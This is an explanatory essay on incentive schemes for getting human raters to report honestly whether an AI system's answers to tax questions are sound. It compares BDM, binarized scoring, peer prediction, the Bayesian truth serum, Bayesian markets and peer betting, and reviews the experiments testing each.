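The gap was larger when the true chance wasn't 50%. In those cases, 52.8% of reports were wrong when the screen showed the exact chances, compared with 20.3% when it didn't. Most of the difference came from reports that moved towards 50%.

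The numbers on the screen help explain why. If the true chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. This looks like a good trade to anyone who overlooks that red is four times as likely as blue, and the honest report raises the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. One student wrote that 50% was attractive because it gave a 75% chance of the money either way.

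Danz and colleagues also had 162 people choose among the same pairs of winning chances without asking them for a probability. Most failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance, so the problem seems to be the incentives rather than the wording of the question. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and found the same pull towards the centre. In a 2024 review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, the three economists conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

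There is some evidence of the same problem with BDM. Sun had 99 people report known chances from 10% to 90%, with a 50-cent bonus on each question. Half of them read a full explanation of BDM, which took about two and a half minutes. The others read a short version, which said only that honesty was in their interest and took 25 seconds. People who read the full explanation and then failed at least one of four questions about the incentives gave wrong reports 23 percentage points more often than the group that read the short version. For people who passed all four, the difference was about one point.

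Sun blames confusion caused by the explanation. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the explanation's effect. People who fail questions about incentives might have made more mistakes even without the explanation, and the group that got no explanation must have included such people too.

Healy doubts the general finding. He and Kagel had teams of two agree on a probability by chat, and searched the chats for attempts to game the payment. Of about 60 teams that used a BDM list, one talked about experimenting with the payoffs and another departed from a belief it had stated. Under the binarized rule, 11 teams experimented and only two departed from a stated belief. Healy then ran a version of the Pittsburgh experiment online with about 500 American adults and couldn't reproduce its result. His participants typed their answers instead of clicking on a slider, and several other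 details differed, so it isn't clear which differences mattered.

Healy's results also suggest that difficulty matters. On easy questions, people did just as well without details of the payment, but on hard ones they did worst without them, perhaps because the details helped them concentrate. Judging a tax answer is much harder than copying a number from the screen. He prefers to explain the payment in the instructions and leave it off the screens where people answer. This seems sensible for raters too, since it tells them how they earn money without showing them a tempting trade beside every answer.

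A coarser question can make the incentive to answer truthfully much stronger. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a belief is above some cutoff. For example, the requester could offer a choice between $20 if the answer is sound and a ticket with a 65% chance of $20. Raters who saw a flaw should take the ticket, and those who saw none should bet on the answer. Choosing wrongly lowers either rater's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which costs them $5 on average, compared with 40 cents for stating 0.60 instead of 0.40. The requester no longer learns the exact probability, but may not need it if they are only deciding which answers to send to a specialist.

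### An experiment with AI recommendations

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected probabilities on a much larger scale, asking 377 Americans for the chance that each person in 160 photographs was over 21. Participants then saw an AI assistant's prediction of whether the person was over 21 and could revise their probability. The researchers knew the true age of each person pictured. They considered BDM but thought it less practical for two reports on every photograph, so they used the binarized rule with a $6 prize. Because of Danz and colleagues' results, they initially told participants only that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning.

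The median participant took four seconds to give the first number, so people can state probabilities quickly enough for routine rating. But only one report in 320 counted toward payment, so an error of 20 percentage points cost less than a tenth of a cent on average. This makes it hard to tell how much of the honesty came from the payment rule and how much from people following the instructions.

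Honest reports were also not especially accurate. About 62% of first reports were on the right side of 50%, although people chose numbers from 96% to 100% more often than any other range of that width. After seeing the AI's recommendation, people were right 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI alone.

### When nobody learns whether the answer is sound

Every experiment so far used questions with known answers. A requester who never finds out whether an answer to a tax question is correct has to settle the bet some other way, and that changes which probability is best for the rater to report.

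| What the requester does with the bet | Best report for every rater |
|---|---|
| Never pays it | 0% |
| Always pays it | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% |
| Pays it 80% of the time, since 80% of answers are sound | 80% |

In each row, the rater's best report is the same whether or not they saw a flaw, so the requester learns nothing about the answer.

Changing the payment formula won't help if the payment depends only on the rater's report and on other things the requester can observe that have no connection with whether the answer is sound. A given report then offers the same chances of the same amounts of money to a rater who saw a flaw as to one who didn't. If both raters want money equally, a report of 40% that is more profitable for one is also more profitable for the other. No such formula can make 40% strictly better for the first rater and 90% strictly better for the second. At most,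 it can pay the same for both reports, so that raters neither gain nor lose money by being honest.

Healy gives the same warning in his note on BDM. Before the experiment ends, the experimenter has to observe the event and prove to participants whether it happened. Healy knows of no method that gives people a strict incentive to report beliefs about events that nobody can observe and verify, and he imagines that such a method is impossible.

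Raters may tell the truth even without an incentive. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a blog summary of a comparison of methods, reports that just asking people online can be at least as accurate as using BDM or the binarized rule. But those people could form their beliefs easily, while a rater judging a tax answer also has to read it closely, and flat pay gives them no reason to do that.

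The requester could base the bet on an event they can observe, but that event has to track correctness closely. Suppose the bet pays $20 unless the tax office objects to the deduction. If the office never objects to a sound answer and objects to 1% of flawed ones, a rater who saw a flaw should state 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.99 = 99.4%, and one who saw none should state 99.9%. Both reports are honest, but they differ too little to be useful. Other raters' reports, or a random check of some answers, might track correctness more closely.

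### When the requester's opinion settles the bet

The requester can always settle the bet by reading the answer and giving a verdict. BDM works for this because everyone can observe the verdict. Healy points out that the same list can even measure one person's belief about another's stated belief. But the rater now does best by stating the chance that the requester will call the answer sound, whatever the rater thinks of it.

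Suppose the requester judges answers no better than a rater does, and so accepts 90% of sound answers and 40% of flawed ones. A rater who sees a flaw, and believes the answer has a 40% chance of being sound, should then state 60%, the same chance they would give of another rater calling the answer sound. Stating 60% cost them 40 cents when the bet depended on whether the answer was actually correct. When it depends on the requester's judgment, 60% is the best report, and stating their real belief of 40% costs them 40 cents.

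In principle, the requester could recover p from the rater's report. Raters who know these acceptance rates should state 0.40 + 0.50p, so the requester can subtract 0.40 and divide by 0.50. A report of 60% implies that p is 0.40, and a report of 85% implies that p is 0.90. This correction requires good estimates of how often the requester is wrong, which are hard to get without knowing the right answers. It also fails if the requester's verdict on a particular answer doesn't depend on its quality. If a polished style gives an answer a 95% chance of approval whether or not it is sound, a rater who has spotted the wrong tax threshold should state 95%, the same as a rater who missed it.

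A careful specialist is a much better judge. If the specialist correctly judges 98% of sound answers and 98% of flawed ones, the rater who sees a flaw should state 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 40.4%, almost exactly their own belief of 40%. The question in the last section relied on a specialist in this way. But specialists are expensive, and a requester who could afford one for every answer would have little need for raters.

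Raters also have to trust whoever gives the verdict. A requester who pays the prizes saves $20 by calling an answer flawed. If a rater thinks an answer is 90% likely to be sound, but suspects that the requester will refuse one deserved prize in five, their best report is 72%. The requester can reduce this suspicion by having someone with no stake in the prizes record the verdict before the raters report, and by showing raters that record afterwards.

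## Paying raters for agreeing with other raters

A requester who can't tell whether an AI's answer to a tax question is sound can give it to two raters and compare their reports. The simplest way to pay them is to give each a bonus, say $1, when their reports match. Whitfill and Slocum paid their raters this general kind of bonus.

### Why a bonus for matching fails

A rater who sees a flaw expects a 60% chance that an honest second rater will call the answer sound, so this rater earns 60 cents on average by saying "sound" and 40 cents by saying "flawed". A rater who sees no flaw earns 85 cents on average by saying "sound". Both earn more by saying "sound", so the requester gets the same report whether or not the raters see a flaw.

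Matching rewards honesty if a rater, whichever judgement they reach, is more likely than not to find that the other rater reached the same one. With the error rates in the example, this is true when between 10% and 60% of the AI system's answers are sound. If half are sound, a rater who sees a flaw and says "flawed" has a 53% chance of matching. Once the system improves beyond 60%, matching stops rewarding honesty, because a rater who finds a flaw expects to be the only one. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, describe the same problem on eBay. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, and would hide the bad experience if paid for agreement.

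Output agreement rules pay two people more the closer their reports are. The best-known case is the ESP game, in which two players see the same image and score points when both type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock might type "bird", in case the other player doesn't know the species. Waggoner and Chen (2014) prove in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that such rules always have an equilibrium in which people report only their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on.

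In the tax example, neither rater knows what the other saw, so their only common knowledge is that 80% of answers are sound. Suppose the requester asks both raters for the probability that the answer is sound and fines each of them the square of the gap between their reports. The honest reports are 40% after seeing a flaw and 90% after seeing none. But a rater who saw a flaw expects an honest partner to report 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 40% = 70% on average, so reporting 70% lowers the expected fine. A rater who saw no flaw does best to report 82.5%. If both expect the other to reason like this, their best reports become 77.5% and 80.6%, and after another round 79.4% and 80.2%. With further rounds, both reports approach 80%, which the requester knew before anyone read the answer.

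The result can be worse when raters have to give a verdict. In one of Waggoner and Chen's examples, adapted here to answers about tax, 40% of answers are sound, 35% have a subtle flaw and 25% have an obvious one. An expert notices every flaw but can't tell which ones a novice would miss. The novice notices only the obvious ones.

If the novice sees no flaw, the answer is sound with probability 40/75, or 53%, so the novice says "sound". An expert who sees a flaw thinks there is a 35/60, or 58%, chance that it is subtle and the novice will say "sound", so the expert says "sound" too. Because the expert always says "sound", the novice does best by saying it too, even when the flaw is obvious. Both raters therefore call every answer sound, although 60% are flawed and both can see the flaw in a quarter of all answers.

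Waggoner and Chen also prove that no payment rule can give every possible pair of raters a strict incentive to reveal more than their common knowledge. Their proof pairs a well-informed rater with one who knows nothing about the answer. The second rater's reports can't vary with the answer's quality, so no payment based on them can give the first rater a reason to reveal that quality. Any rule that does better has to assume something about what the raters know.

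### Honesty that depends on other raters' honesty

Under BDM, a random device sets the price, so a rater doesn't need to predict what anybody else will do. When the requester pays raters by comparing their reports, the second rater's report replaces that price, and the first rater has to predict it.

Suppose the second rater says "sound" about everything without reading. Those reports don't depend on whether the answer is sound, so, as the last section showed, no payment based on them can make honesty strictly better both for a rater who saw a flaw and for one who saw none. No payment rule can therefore make honesty the uniquely best choice regardless of what other raters do. A flat fee doesn't penalize honesty, and Waggoner and Chen point out that a designer who is satisfied with that can ask for the truth and pay everyone the same.

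A designer who wants a positive reward for honesty has to settle for a truthful equilibrium, in which honesty maximises each rater's expected score if everyone else responds truthfully. Economists who study these rules often use "incentive-compatible" in this weaker sense, as *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) does. If a rater suspects that the others are careless, honesty may not be the best strategy.

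### Scoring a forecast of the other rater's report

Miller and colleagues' solution is called the peer-prediction method. For the tax example it works like this:

1. The rater reads the answer and reports "sound" or "flawed".
2. The requester turns this report into a forecast of what a second rater will say. A report of "flawed" becomes a 60% chance that the second rater says "sound", and a report of "sound" becomes an 85% chance.
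3. The second rater reports, and the requester pays the first rater according to how good the forecast was.

Any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities will do. Under the quadratic rule, the rater loses the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened, counting "sound" as 1 and "flawed" as 0. For a rater who saw a flaw, the average loss from an honest report is

0.60 × 0.40² + 0.40 × 0.60² = 0.24

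and the average loss from saying "sound" is

0.60 × 0.15² + 0.40 × 0.85² = 0.3025

| Report | Loss if the second rater says "sound" | Loss if the second rater says "flawed" | Average loss after seeing a flaw | Average loss after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| "Sound" | 0.0225 | 0.7225 | 0.3025 | 0.1275 |

Both raters now do best by reporting honestly. A rater who saw a flaw believes there is a 60% chance that the second rater will say "sound", so they want to be scored on a 60% forecast, and the requester uses that forecast only if they say "flawed". They don't have to work out the 60% themselves, provided they trust the requester to calculate it correctly.

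The requester can make these payments much simpler by adding an amount that depends only on the second rater's report. The first rater can't influence that report, so the added amount doesn't change the first rater's incentives. Suppose each unit of loss costs the first rater $1, and the requester adds 16 cents when the second rater says "sound" and 72.25 cents when the second rater says "flawed". The first rater then earns 13.75 cents if both say "sound", 36.25 cents if both say "flawed", and nothing if they disagree. This is again a matching bonus, but it pays more for agreeing on the rarer verdict. A rater who saw a flaw earns an average of 14.5 cents by saying so and 8.25 cents by saying "sound".

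These amounts are too small to pay for careful reading. A rater who says "sound" every time without reading earns 11 cents per answer on average, and a careful, honest rater earns 12.25 cents. Miller and colleagues prove that the requester can cover any fixed cost of effort by multiplying all the payments by a large enough number. If reading takes two minutes and the rater values their time at $15 an hour, reading costs them 50 cents, so the requester has to multiply the payments by at least 40. The bonuses become $5.50 and $14.50, and the average payment is $4.90 per answer. The requester can lower the average by subtracting a fixed amount from every payment, but then raters lose money whenever they disagree.

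### What the requester has to know in advance

The requester needs the 60% and 85% forecasts before paying anyone. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings, which doesn't require knowing which answers were sound. If pairs of honest raters had read 1,000 earlier answers, both would have rated 680 of them sound and 80 flawed, and they would have disagreed on the other 240. Picking one rater from each pair at random gives about 200 "flawed" ratings. The other rater says "sound" in about 120 of those cases, which gives the 60% forecast.

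But the requester can rely on this history only if the raters who produced it were honest, and the requester introduced the payments because raters might not be. Cvitanić and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume that the requester knows these probabilities.

Raters still do best by reporting honestly when the forecasts are slightly wrong. Under the quadratic rule, a rater does best by choosing the report whose forecast is closer to their own belief. The midpoint between 60% and 85% is 72.5%, so honesty remains best as long as raters who saw a flaw put the chance of hearing "sound" below 72.5% and the others put it above. This can fail if the AI system improves and the requester keeps using the old forecasts. If 90% of its answers are now sound, a rater who sees a flaw expects to hear "sound" with probability 70% and still reports honestly. If 95% are sound, the probability is 78%, and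 the rater does best by hiding the flaw.

The same midpoint determines how many of the other raters can be dishonest before the rule fails. If some raters call everything sound without reading it, a rater who saw a flaw should still report it as long as at least 69% of the others are honest.

Paying raters for agreement can reward them for approving a persuasive error, and better averages can't fix this. Suppose a rater is certain that an answer uses the wrong tax threshold, but knows that only one rater in ten would notice. They expect the second rater to say "sound" with probability 0.90, so they do best by saying "sound" too. Miller and colleagues compare people in this position to the "yes men" in a 1993 model by the economist Canice Prendergast, who have some idea of what the boss thinks and adjust their reports towards it.

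Their remedy is to ask raters about everything that would help predict the second report. The requester could ask whether the answer is flawed and, if so, how easy the flaw is to miss, then use a different forecast for each kind of flaw. This requires even more data on how raters behave.

Raters also have to believe that honesty pays. With the matching bonuses above, a rater who honestly reports a flaw earns nothing 60% of the time and could reasonably conclude that reporting flaws is a mistake. Few raters will check the proof themselves, so Miller and colleagues suggest having independent experts or auditors vouch for the system.

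### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, published a rule in *Science* in 2004 that doesn't require the requester to know the forecasts. His Bayesian truth serum gets them from the raters, by asking two questions about each answer:

- Is it sound or flawed?
- What percentage of the other raters will say each?

The rule pays for verdicts that turn out to be more common than the raters collectively predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for a verdict as

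log (actual share of raters who gave it / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Raters also earn a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

Suppose many raters read the same tax answer. Those who see a flaw predict that 40% of raters will say "flawed", and those who see none predict 15%. If the answer is flawed, 60% of the raters see the flaw, and the geometric mean of the predictions is 0.40^0.6 × 0.15^0.4, or 27%. The verdict "flawed" is much more common than predicted and scores log(0.60/0.27) = 0.80, using natural logarithms. If the answer is sound, only 10% say "flawed", compared with a prediction of about 17%, and the score is −0.50.

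| Verdict | Score if the answer is sound | Score if it is flawed | Average after seeing a flaw | Average after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| "Sound" | 0.09 | −0.54 | −0.29 | 0.03 |

Raters who see a flaw and raters who don't both do best by answering honestly, because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A rater who sees a flaw expects more "flawed" verdicts than a rater who sees none. The average prediction mixes the two groups, so this rater expects it to be too low and "flawed" to be more common than predicted. A rater who sees no flaw expects the same of "sound". A verdict can score well without being popular, as long as it is more common than raters predicted.

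Psychologists have found this link between people's own views and their predictions in many experiments. In a 1977 study by Ross, Greene and House, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign thought more of their fellow students would agree to do it than unwilling students did. The effect became known as "false consensus", but Robyn Dawes later argued it can be a rational inference from a sample of one.

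The rule can also help the requester find good raters. Cvitanić and colleagues show that when everyone is honest, the full scores rank people by the probability they gave to the truth. If an answer is sound, raters who saw no flaw and gave it a 0.90 chance of being sound score higher than raters who saw a flaw and gave it a 0.40 chance. This holds even though the requester never learns that the answer was sound.

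### A common prior and many respondents

Prelec's proof assumes a common prior, meaning that before reading an answer, all raters have the same beliefs about how often answers are sound and how often people miss flaws. The requester doesn't need to know those beliefs. Under this assumption, everyone who sees a flaw would make the same prediction, but Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably in practice.

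A rater can profit from lying when raters hold different beliefs about the group. Suppose a rater who saw a flaw knows that the requester has just hired many beginners, who miss most flaws, and thinks that the other raters don't know this. The rater expects 75% of verdicts to be "sound", but expects the other raters to predict only 65% on average. "Sound" would score log(0.75/0.65) = 0.14 and "flawed" would score log(0.25/0.35) = −0.34, so the rater expects a higher score for saying "sound".

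Persuasive errors are also a problem here if raters can only answer "sound" or "flawed". Suppose one rater in ten notices the wrong threshold. The nine who miss it predict 15% "flawed" verdicts, and the actual share is 10%. Even if the rater who notices the error predicts 10%, "flawed" is less common than the group predicted, so it scores −0.36, while "sound" scores 0.05. A rater who understands how persuasive the error is would therefore score higher by not reporting it.

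The proof also assumes so many respondents that no single report affects the shares. According to Cvitanić and colleagues, researchers have since developed versions for small groups, beginning with Witkowski and Parkes's 2012 version for questions with two possible judgements. The original rule may work with few respondents in practice, because the scores in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments changed little as the number of respondents grew from 10 to about 36. But even ten raters, paid 50 cents each to read, would cost $5 per tax answer before any bonus. Weaver and Prelec suggest saving some effort by collecting predictions from only a small random sample of respondents.

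### Experiments with invented names

Weaver and Prelec tested whether the truth serum makes people more honest by asking them which names and terms on a list they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so claiming to recognise one was either a lie or a mistake. Participants also predicted how many others would claim to recognise each item.

In the first experiment, 133 people saw 72 items. Those in the truth-serum groups were told that the top-scoring third would get $25 each, while in the other groups a random third got $25. Some people also earned 10 cents for every item they said they recognised. The second experiment had 117 participants and 60 items. People earned money in proportion to their score on each item and saw the payment straight away. The reward for saying they recognised an item rose to 25 cents.

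| Group | Invented items claimed, first experiment | Invented items claimed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No extra incentive | 20% | 24% |
| Paid to claim items | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and paid to claim items | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum reduced false claims and almost cancelled the effect of paying people to make them. It had little effect on real items, which people claimed to recognise 58% of the time without it and 57% or 54% with it. In the second experiment, people's total scores under the truth serum correlated strongly (0.69) with how well they told real items from invented ones.

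The first experiment also shows how much the rule depends on other people's honesty. Weaver and Prelec calculated what the scores would have been in the group that was paid to claim items and had no truth serum. Claiming an invented item would have scored 0.23 on average and denying it 0.08, so the rule would have rewarded lying. In the two truth-serum groups, people lost more than 0.9 points for claiming an invented item.

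Some false claims were probably honest mistakes, which the payments couldn't prevent. Under the truth serum, 54% of people in the second experiment still claimed to recognise "interjunction", an invented term that looks like "interjection".

It is harder to tell whether the payments themselves changed people's behaviour. The truth-serum groups read that an MIT professor had invented a method that rewards honesty, and that alone might have made them more honest. In a third experiment, 27 people got no explanation and only saw what they earned after each item. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests they learned from the payments. But Weaver and Prelec based those payments on scores from the previous experiment, where people had mostly been honest, so this doesn't show that a group would become honest without being told to.

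They also compared the truth serum with an oath. Among 70 people who earned 15 cents for each item they claimed, those who had signed a promise to tell the truth claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the truth serum.

### Later tests on opinions

People's opinions are harder to check than their knowledge of invented names. In a fifth experiment, Weaver and Prelec had 114 people vote on whether everyone in their group should donate $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was real, 44% voted in favour, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical. Adding the truth serum to the hypothetical vote lowered the figure to 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with the rule beforehand. This is encouraging, but the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the experiment can't rule out a remaining gap of 20 percentage points between real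 votes and hypothetical votes with the truth serum. An earlier study by Barrage and Lee found that the truth serum reduced this kind of exaggeration but didn't eliminate it.

Other results are mixed. *Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) cites large online experiments by Frank and colleagues that supported the truth serum in 2017. Some of them used coin flips and dice rolls, where researchers know what honest reports should look like overall. But two registered reports, in which researchers commit to an analysis before collecting data, found no benefit from the truth serum.

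The first, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022) by Schoenegger and Verheyen, tried to replicate an earlier finding that the truth serum changes people's answers to survey questions. The study planned for 700 British participants in four groups, who rated their agreement with seven statements on subjects such as determinism and the morality of torture. People paid under the truth serum didn't answer significantly differently from those paid a flat fee. This counts against the earlier finding, but we may learn little from it about dishonest raters, because few people have a reason to lie about determinism. Schoenegger and Verheyen also found weak evidence that just asking people to predict others' answers changes their own.

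Neville and Williams chose questions that people have a reason to lie about. They asked 877 people in six English-speaking countries whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements, and assumed that more agreement meant more honesty. Participants earned £1, and in the truth-serum groups the top-scoring half could earn up to £1 more. These groups agreed with the statements less than the flat-fee group, the opposite of what Neville and Williams had predicted. Paying half the bonus midway through, to show participants that it was real, made no significant difference.

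Neville and Williams conclude that the result casts serious doubt on the truth serum for sensitive questions. Another possible explanation is that the bonus made people read more carefully. Someone who clicks at random agrees with unpleasant statements fairly often, so more careful reading could lower agreement even if nobody became less honest. Weaver and Prelec found that people spent an average of 7 minutes 23 seconds on the survey under the truth serum, compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds without it. Neville and Williams' design can't separate the two explanations, because they couldn't check what any participant really thought.

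## Letting raters bet on other raters' answers at a random price

BDM's random price also works for a bet whose payout depends on what other raters say about the same answer, so nobody has to establish whether the answer is sound.

### Pricing a claim on colleagues' verdicts

Suppose many raters read the same tax answer, and each can buy a claim that pays $1 times the share of the other raters who call the answer sound. If 70% do, the claim pays 70 cents. The requester sells these claims through BDM, at random prices from $0 to $1.

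A rater who cares only about the average payment does best by stating what they expect the claim to pay. If the other raters are honest, that is 60 cents for a rater who saw a flaw and 85 cents for one who saw none. Both prices are truthful, but they are forecasts of what the other raters will say. The rater who saw a flaw gives the answer a 0.40 chance of being sound, and the one who saw none gives it a 0.90 chance.

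The requester can infer a rater's private judgement from the price only if they know how the two are related. If 80% of the AI system's answers are sound, a price of 60 cents means the rater saw a flaw. But if only 23% are sound, a rater who saw no flaw would also state 60 cents. A requester testing a new system may not know which case applies.

BDM makes a rater's forecast honest whatever the other raters do, but the forecast may be useless. If the others call every answer sound without reading it, every rater's honest price is $1, even for a bad answer. The scheme also gives raters no reason to read the answers before judging them, because it pays them for their own forecasts and not for the verdicts that settle other raters' claims.

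### Why the price range matters

The requester can reward verdicts by having each rater trade the claim at the random price. A rater who says "sound" buys the claim, and one who says "flawed" sells it, receiving the price and paying out whatever the claim turns out to be worth.

This fails if the price can be anything from $0 to $1. The average price is then 50 cents, but a rater who saw a flaw still expects the claim to pay 60 cents. That rater gains 10 cents on average by lying and buying, and loses 10 cents on average by selling honestly.

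Letting raters refuse bad trades doesn't solve the problem. A rater who saw a flaw would buy at prices below 60 cents and sell at prices above it. The range of prices below 60 cents is wider than the range above it, so saying "sound" is still more profitable.

| Rule | Average gain from "flawed" after seeing a flaw | Average gain from "sound" after seeing a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Raters must trade, at prices from $0 to $1 | −10 cents | 10 cents |
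| Raters may refuse, at prices from $0 to $1 | 8 cents | 18 cents |
| Raters must trade, at prices from 60 to 85 cents | 12.5 cents | −12.5 cents |

In the last row, raters earn more on average by answering honestly, because every price lies between the values that the two kinds of rater place on the bet. A rater who saw a flaw values it at 60 cents, and one who saw no flaw values it at 85 cents. At the average price of 72.5 cents, the first gains 12.5 cents by selling and the second gains 12.5 cents by buying. But to set this price range, the requester would have to know both values in advance.

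### Bayesian markets

Baillon (2017), in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, found a way to keep trades within the right range without knowing it. For the tax example, his market works like this:

1. Each rater reads the answer and reports "sound" or "flawed".
2. The requester draws a random price between $0 and $1 for a claim that pays $1 times the share of "sound" reports.
3. Raters who said "sound" decide whether to buy at that price, and raters who said "flawed" decide whether to sell.
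4. The requester acts as market maker, taking the other side of every trade. They sell to willing buyers only if more than half of the raters who said "flawed" want to sell, and they buy from willing sellers only if more than half of the raters who said "sound" want to buy.
5. The requester counts the reports. Buyers gain the claim's value minus the price, and sellers gain the price minus the value.

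Step 4 serves the same purpose as the earlier narrow price range. If the other raters are honest, all sellers refuse prices below 60 cents and all buyers refuse prices above 85 cents, so trades happen only between those prices. A rater who saw a flaw would like to say "sound" and buy cheaply, but nobody will sell at a price that rater would find cheap, so the requester cancels the trade.

Suppose the price is 70 cents. If the answer is flawed, 40% of raters call it sound, and each seller gains 30 cents. If the answer is sound, 90% call it sound, and each seller loses 20 cents. A rater who saw a flaw and puts the chance that the answer is flawed at 60% expects to gain 0.60 × 30 − 0.40 × 20 = 10 cents by selling.

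The price falls in the trading range a quarter of the time. An honest rater gains an average of 12.5 cents when it does, or about 3.1 cents averaged over all prices. Baillon's general formula for this overall average is half the square of the gap between the two expectations, here 0.25² / 2. A rater who saw a flaw cannot profit by saying "sound", because they would lose money on every trade that could go through.

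Baillon's theorem is that honest reporting is a truthful equilibrium. It rests on several assumptions:

- raters share a common prior, which Prelec's truth serum also requires;
- raters who reach the same judgement expect the same share of "sound" reports, and those who saw no flaw expect a larger share than those who saw one;
- raters care only about their average payment, and trade only if they expect a gain;
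- there are so many raters that one report can't change the share, and some raters reach each judgement.

Baillon also shows that the method still works when raters' priors differ somewhat, as long as each rater's expectations stay closer to those of raters who reached the same judgement than to those of raters who didn't.

Unlike the truth serum, the market doesn't require raters to predict a percentage. It also doesn't need the past data that Miller and colleagues' method uses to calculate forecasts. If everyone says "sound", there are no sellers, so nobody earns anything, whereas a matching bonus would pay everyone in full.

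The requester has to act as an intermediary because raters who traded directly would learn about each other's judgments. A rater who saw a flaw and met a willing buyer would realise that somebody else had seen none. Both would then give the answer a 0.60 chance of being sound and value the claim at 70 cents, so they would have no reason to trade. Economists call the general version of this result the no-trade theorem. In Baillon's market, raters don't find out how many others are on each side until trading ends.

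The requester pays for this role, at 3.1 cents per rater, because every rater expects to make a profit. A rater who doesn't read can still earn 2 cents on average by saying "sound" and buying at any price below 80 cents, which is what they expect the claim to pay. Reading adds only 1.1 cents. If reading takes time the rater values at 50 cents, the claim has to pay about $44 times the share before reading is worthwhile, and a rater could then lose up to $20 on one answer. The requester could make trades more frequent by drawing prices near the likely trading range more often, since the theorem holds for any distribution that gives every price some chance.

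### Smaller groups and partly honest raters

Few requesters will collect hundreds of verdicts on one answer, but Baillon's version for small groups works with as few as four raters. Each rater trades a claim on the reports of three randomly chosen others, so their own report can't affect its value. The requester cancels the trade if those three all agree. In the tax example they would all agree 64% of the time, so a rater could earn money from the trade on at most 36% of answers.

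An earlier draft, Baillon (2016), *A market to read minds*, is closer to BDM. Raters who say "sound" state the most they would pay for the claim, and raters who say "flawed" state the least they would accept. A buyer gets the claim only if the random price lies between that buyer's bid and the sellers' average asking price, and the same rule applies in reverse to sellers. Raters do best by stating the claim's expected value, so the requester also learns the 60 and 85 cents. In the later version, raters say only whether they want to trade at one price, which is easier to answer but tells the requester less.

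Baillon proves in the draft that honesty remains best even if other raters are only partly honest, as long as raters who see no flaw are more likely to say "sound" than those who see one. Suppose half of the raters call everything sound. Then 95% of raters will approve a sound answer and 70% a flawed one, so a rater who saw a flaw expects the claim to pay 80 cents and one who saw none expects 92.5 cents. The gap is half as wide as before, so raters gain less money by being honest, but selling is still the right choice after seeing a flaw.

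These markets handle only yes-or-no questions. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) regards the Bayesian market as a simple bet and considers it promising in practice, and it suggests running several markets to get around this limit. A requester could ask whether the answer has at least a 50% chance of being sound, then at least 60%, and so on. Baillon warns that related markets can influence one another if the same people trade in all of them. He suggests asking each person only one of the questions, which requires more raters.

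### Fixing the price in advance

A requester who knows how often raters say "sound" can use a simpler method. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) sets the price at the share of "sound" judgments that everyone expects before reading the output, which is 80 cents in the tax example. A rater who says "sound" buys at that price and one who says "flawed" sells at it, so raters don't decide separately whether to trade.

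A rater who saw a flaw expects the claim to pay 60 cents and gains 20 cents by selling. A rater who saw no flaw expects 85 cents and gains 5 cents by buying. A rater who hasn't read the answer expects 80 cents, so they gain nothing on average from either report. Reading is worth 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 20 = 8 cents, seven times as much as in the Bayesian market. A claim that pays $6.25 times the share would cover 50 cents of reading time.

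The price only has to stay between the two expectations. If the AI system improves until 95% of its answers are sound, a rater who sees a flaw expects the claim to pay 78 cents and one who sees none expects 89 cents, so the old price of 80 cents still works. At 97%, a rater who sees a flaw expects 82 cents, which is more than the price, and so expects to earn more by saying "sound". Raters and the requester also have to expect the same share of sound answers before the raters read anything.

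Baillon and colleagues tested whether peer betting makes people work harder. They showed 210 American students pairs of boxes containing coloured balls and asked which box in each pair was the real one. Before answering, participants could see a ball from the real box if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. One group earned a flat £3.25. A second gained 20p for each correct answer and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third bet on what their peers would choose.

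People paid for accuracy did the counting 23 percentage points more often than the flat-fee group, and people who bet on their peers did it 14 to 16 points more often. This is good evidence that peer bets can motivate effort, although the 95% interval for the 16-point estimate runs from 5 to 27 points. The researchers told participants how many balls of each colour the two boxes held in total, which made the correct price obvious, but a requester would have to estimate that price.

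In a second study, British residents said whether they had broken Covid-19 safety guidance, and the price was the previous week's rate. More people admitted breaking it when betting than when paid a flat fee. The bets therefore moved answers in the expected direction, but the true rate is unknown, so we can't tell whether the answers became accurate.

### Betting one answer against another

Baillon and Xu (2021), in *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, avoid prices by having people compare two items. In their top-flop bet, a rater reads one tax answer and bets on whether it will get a higher or lower rating than another answer chosen at random. Betting that it will get a higher rating counts as saying "sound", and betting that it will get a lower one counts as saying "flawed". A correct bet wins a fixed prize, and a tie pays nothing.

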